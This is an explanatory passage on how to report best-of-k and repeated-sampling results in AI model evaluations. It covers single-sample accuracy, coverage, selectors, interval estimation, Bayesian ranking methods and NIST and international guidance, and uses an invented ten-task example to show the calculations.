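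An evaluator who publishes a best-of-k figure should also give:

- k, the total number of samples per task and the formula for the estimate
- the model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and any other sampling settings
- the selector, and exactly what information it has
- the cost per task, including failed attempts and the selector's own computation
- single-sample accuracy, from the same model with the same settings
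- a label on any coverage figure stating that it is an upper bound on selected accuracy
- the number of tasks, and an interval that takes account of it

Reporting the temperature alone doesn't fully describe the settings. According to *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. The same model can also perform noticeably differently depending on the provider.

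The network recommends tuning prompts and settings on separate tasks from those used for the final score. Selectors should also be chosen on separate tasks. If an evaluator tries twenty voting rules on the test tasks and reports the best result, that result partly relies on an oracle, because the evaluator used the test scores to choose the rule.

The upper bound applies only to systems that return one of the k samples. A system that reads ten failed attempts and writes an eleventh could still solve the task. Its developer should treat the whole procedure as one attempt and report how often the final answer is right.

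For the ten-task pool (four tasks with nine correct samples, four with one and two with none), a report might begin: "We drew ten samples for each of ten tasks, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0.8, at $0.05 per sample. The selector is a majority vote that sees only the final answers." The tasks, settings and prices are invented, and the wrong answers to each task match one another.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval for similar tasks | Cost per task |
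|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 40% | 9–71% | $0.05 |
| All-10 success | 0% | 0–31% | $0.50 |
| Selected accuracy (majority vote) | 40% | 12–74% | $0.50 |
| Coverage at k = 10 (upper bound on selected accuracy) | 80% | 44–97% | $0.50 |

The vote recovers none of the headroom and costs ten times as much as a single sample. A user with a reliable checker could do better by stopping at the first correct sample. If the samples come in random order, this takes an average of 1.1 samples for a task with nine correct samples, 5.5 for a task with one, and all ten for a task with none. The average across all tasks is 4.64 samples, which costs $0.23 per task, or $0.29 per solved task, excluding the cost of the checker.

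### Extra samples can't replace extra tasks

The intervals are wide because there are only ten tasks. Treating the 100 samples as independent would give a much narrower interval for single-sample accuracy, about 30% to 50%. But nine correct answers on one task mostly show that this task is easy for the model, and are weak evidence about whether it can solve a different one.

Suppose there are M tasks with n samples each. Let B be the variance of the success probability p between tasks, and W the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance between samples from the same task. The standard error of single-sample accuracy, as an estimate for similar tasks, is

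√((B + W/n) / M).

More samples reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In the ten-task pool, B is about 0.179 and W about 0.08.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Total samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 16.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 13.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 13.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |

Testing 100 tasks with one sample each gives a far better estimate of single-sample accuracy than testing ten tasks with a thousand samples each. Measuring coverage at k = 10 requires at least ten samples per task, so an evaluator who wants both measures has to compromise between more tasks and more samples per task.

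If the question is only how well the model does on these ten tasks, the variance between tasks doesn't matter, and the standard error falls to √(W/(nM)), or 2.8 points. The interval is then about 34% to 46%. Treating all 100 samples as independent therefore gives an interval that is too wide for this question and too narrow for how well the model does on tasks of this kind in general.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities *benchmark accuracy* (on a fixed set of questions) and *generalized accuracy* (on all potential questions like them). They tested ways of estimating both quantities, using simulated data and results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized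 accuracy include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

For generalized accuracy, they recommend considering a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. This model gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, but with narrower intervals.

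The narrower intervals depend on the assumptions. A normal distribution of difficulty may be a poor fit if a model always solves some tasks and never solves others. Evaluators can check the fit, which can also reveal badly designed questions.

The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Extra attempts would therefore probably help more on the logic questions, if the user could recognise a correct answer.

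For measures without a simple formula, such as the selected accuracy of a complicated judge, an evaluator can use the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws M tasks at random from the original M, with repeats allowed, keeps all of each task's samples together, and recalculates the score. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results. Questions about the same document should also stay together.

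The bootstrap can fail with few tasks. No task in the ten-task pool has ten correct samples, so every bootstrap result for all-10 success is 0% and the interval has zero width. The table above uses an exact binomial interval instead, which extends to 31%. An evaluator can test an interval method beforehand on simulated data where the true accuracy is known. The job-search company Indeed ran such a test in *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), using 2,000 simulated evaluations for each combination of input count and runs per input, and 5,000 bootstrap samples for each evaluation.

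Comparing two models on the same tasks takes less data than comparing them on different tasks, because hard tasks are often hard for both. Suppose a second model gets three correct samples on each of the four tasks where the first got one, and matches the first on every other task. The second model scores 48% and the first 40%, with standard errors of 12.0 and 13.7 points. The second model is ahead on four tasks and behind on none, and the average difference per task is 8 points with a standard error of only 3.3. These per-task differences are much better evidence that the second model would also lead on similar tasks than the two scores alone, which make the lead look like noise.

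### The Bayesian method of Hariri and colleagues

Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability. Before seeing any samples, they treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for each task. After c correct samples out of n, the estimate for that task is

m = (c + 1)/(n + 2),

with variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3). They average the estimates over the tasks and combine the variances into an interval. For the ten-task pool, this gives 41.7%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 48%.

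The estimate is above the observed 40% because the starting assumption pulls every task's estimate towards one half. Hariri and colleagues prove that if all models have the same number of samples, the method ranks them in the same order as average accuracy. It adds an interval that needs no bootstrap and never has zero width. The method also handles graded answers, with a chosen number of points for each grade.

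They first tested it on eleven simulated models with known success rates on 30 questions. Rankings by average accuracy approached the true order with fewer trials than rankings by pass@k or all-k success, but models with similar accuracies still needed many trials. For two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 trials per question gave the right order 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199.

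They then ran real models 80 times on each question in four maths competitions. With eleven models, the ranking by average accuracy settled after an average of 44 trials for one competition and 27 for another, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. On AIME 2025, in some orderings of the trials, the ranking still hadn't settled after all 80. With 20 models, the rankings didn't settle for any of the four competitions.

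These results are good evidence for ranking by average accuracy when that is what matters. They are weaker evidence against pass@k, which measures something different, because a ranking counted as settled only when it matched the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials. In the business tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra beat Kimi-K3 on single-sample accuracy but was far behind on pass@20, and more samples wouldn't make those two rankings agree. A fairer test of pass@k's stability would compare pass@k from a few samples with pass@k from very many.

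Hariri and colleagues also recommend declaring a winner only if the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious: when the intervals have equal width, it requires a gap about 40% larger than a standard 95% test of the difference does. However, the intervals describe performance on a fixed set of questions, so a model that clearly wins on 30 competition problems may not win on another 30.

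The starting assumption can also distort results when nearly all success rates are close to zero, as in many security tests. Suppose an attacker makes 15 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and all 600 fail. The method still estimates a success rate of 1/17, or 5.9%, with an interval of roughly 4.2% to 7.6%. An evaluator could instead use an earlier model's results as the starting point. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, using up to four earlier trials per question improved rankings when the new model had only a few trials, but using eight or more made rankings worse once the new model had many.

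### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guide covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. In July, the network of national institutes still cited the draft as the current version.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, describes how the draft treats repeated runs. The draft lists the number of trials per question as a setting and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It distinguishes variation between a model's outputs from variation in the choice of questions, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as averages. It also notes that high-stakes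 risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case.

The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task. They also ask for the variance across runs of each task, tests with reworded instructions, and a measure of how severe the failures are. They want agents to state their confidence so that evaluators can score it against the results with proper scoring rules. Their reason is that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably.

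They base this on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. They also found that mistakes in an answer key distort reliability scores more than they distort accuracy. When they removed known grading errors from τ-bench, almost every agent's predictability score improved, because agents no longer lost credit for being confident about correct work.

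Five runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent overall, but not to show that it is reliable on a particular task. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will pass all five runs 59% of the time. The comment also doesn't discuss coverage or selectors, so it is more useful for the first two rows of the decision table than for the others.

The network's guide is the most explicit about best-of-k scores. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first guide. The network asks evaluators to run several trials per question and document how many, report uncertainty, and keep full records of inputs and outputs. It warns that pass@k, a majority vote and an average over trials measure different things, and asks evaluators to choose the one that fits their purpose and state which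 they used.

However, the guide doesn't call for reporting single-sample accuracy beside pass@k, or for stating whether a user could identify the correct sample. An evaluator could follow it, report "pass@10: 80%" for the ten-task pool, and leave readers to assume that users will get correct answers 80% of the time. The guide sets no minimum number of trials and covers agents only in part. It excludes attacks on safeguards, the interpretation of results, and studies of how much AI helps people.

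Uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people, would fill one of these gaps. They compare what people achieve with an AI system and without it, for example with only an internet search. The person decides which answers to trust, so the result already includes the effect of a human selector. NIST opened a draft guide to such studies for comment from 24 November to 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

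### Changing selectors, costs and headline numbers

Selectors improve quickly, so a selected accuracy measured this spring may already be lower than a current selector would achieve. Coverage doesn't depend on the selector, which is a good reason to publish it, but a buyer also needs the selected accuracy to know what the system does now. If evaluators keep the samples, they can run next year's selector on them without querying the model again and find out how much of any improvement comes from the selector.

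The selector is part of the product. After an earlier meeting of the network, the AI Security Institute reported that members agreed evaluators should test AI systems and not only the models inside them, but had not settled how to do so. Selected accuracy is one measure of the whole system.

The computation required is a more serious objection, particularly for agents whose runs take hours, but most of the reporting list adds almost none. An evaluator who has drawn ten samples per task to compute pass@10 can use the same samples to calculate single-sample accuracy, all-10 success and a majority vote. Publishing the number of correct samples for each task lets readers calculate pass@k for any smaller k. Only adding a judge or new tests takes much more computation.

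If drawing many samples for every task is too expensive, the evaluator can do so for only some tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, drawing 16 samples for each takes 8,000 runs. Drawing one for each task and another 15 for a random 100 tasks takes 2,000. If coverage is 80%, its standard error rises from 1.8 to 4 points, which is often still small enough to show whether the gap between coverage and selected accuracy is large. The evaluator must choose the 100 tasks at random, because picking the hard ones would bias the estimate.

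Evaluators can also add trials only until the interval is narrow enough, as Hariri and colleagues suggest. They should fix the required width in advance, because stopping as soon as their preferred model takes the lead would favour that model.

Leaderboards, buyers and journalists often want a single number, which is fine if it matches the use. For a general benchmark with no particular use in mind, single-sample accuracy is the best default because it assumes no selector or checker. For a security test, the number should be attack success within a realistic number of attempts. Averaging several measures into one index is worse than choosing one. For the ten-task pool, an equal mix of single-sample accuracy and coverage gives 60%, which no user in the decision table would experience.

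Headline scores also have to be measured the same way each time. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. If the old model faced ten attacks per scenario and the new one faced only one, the new model could score better without being any safer. A developer who changes k, the selector or the attacker should rerun the old model with the new setup. If that is no longer possible, the two scores should go in separate charts.
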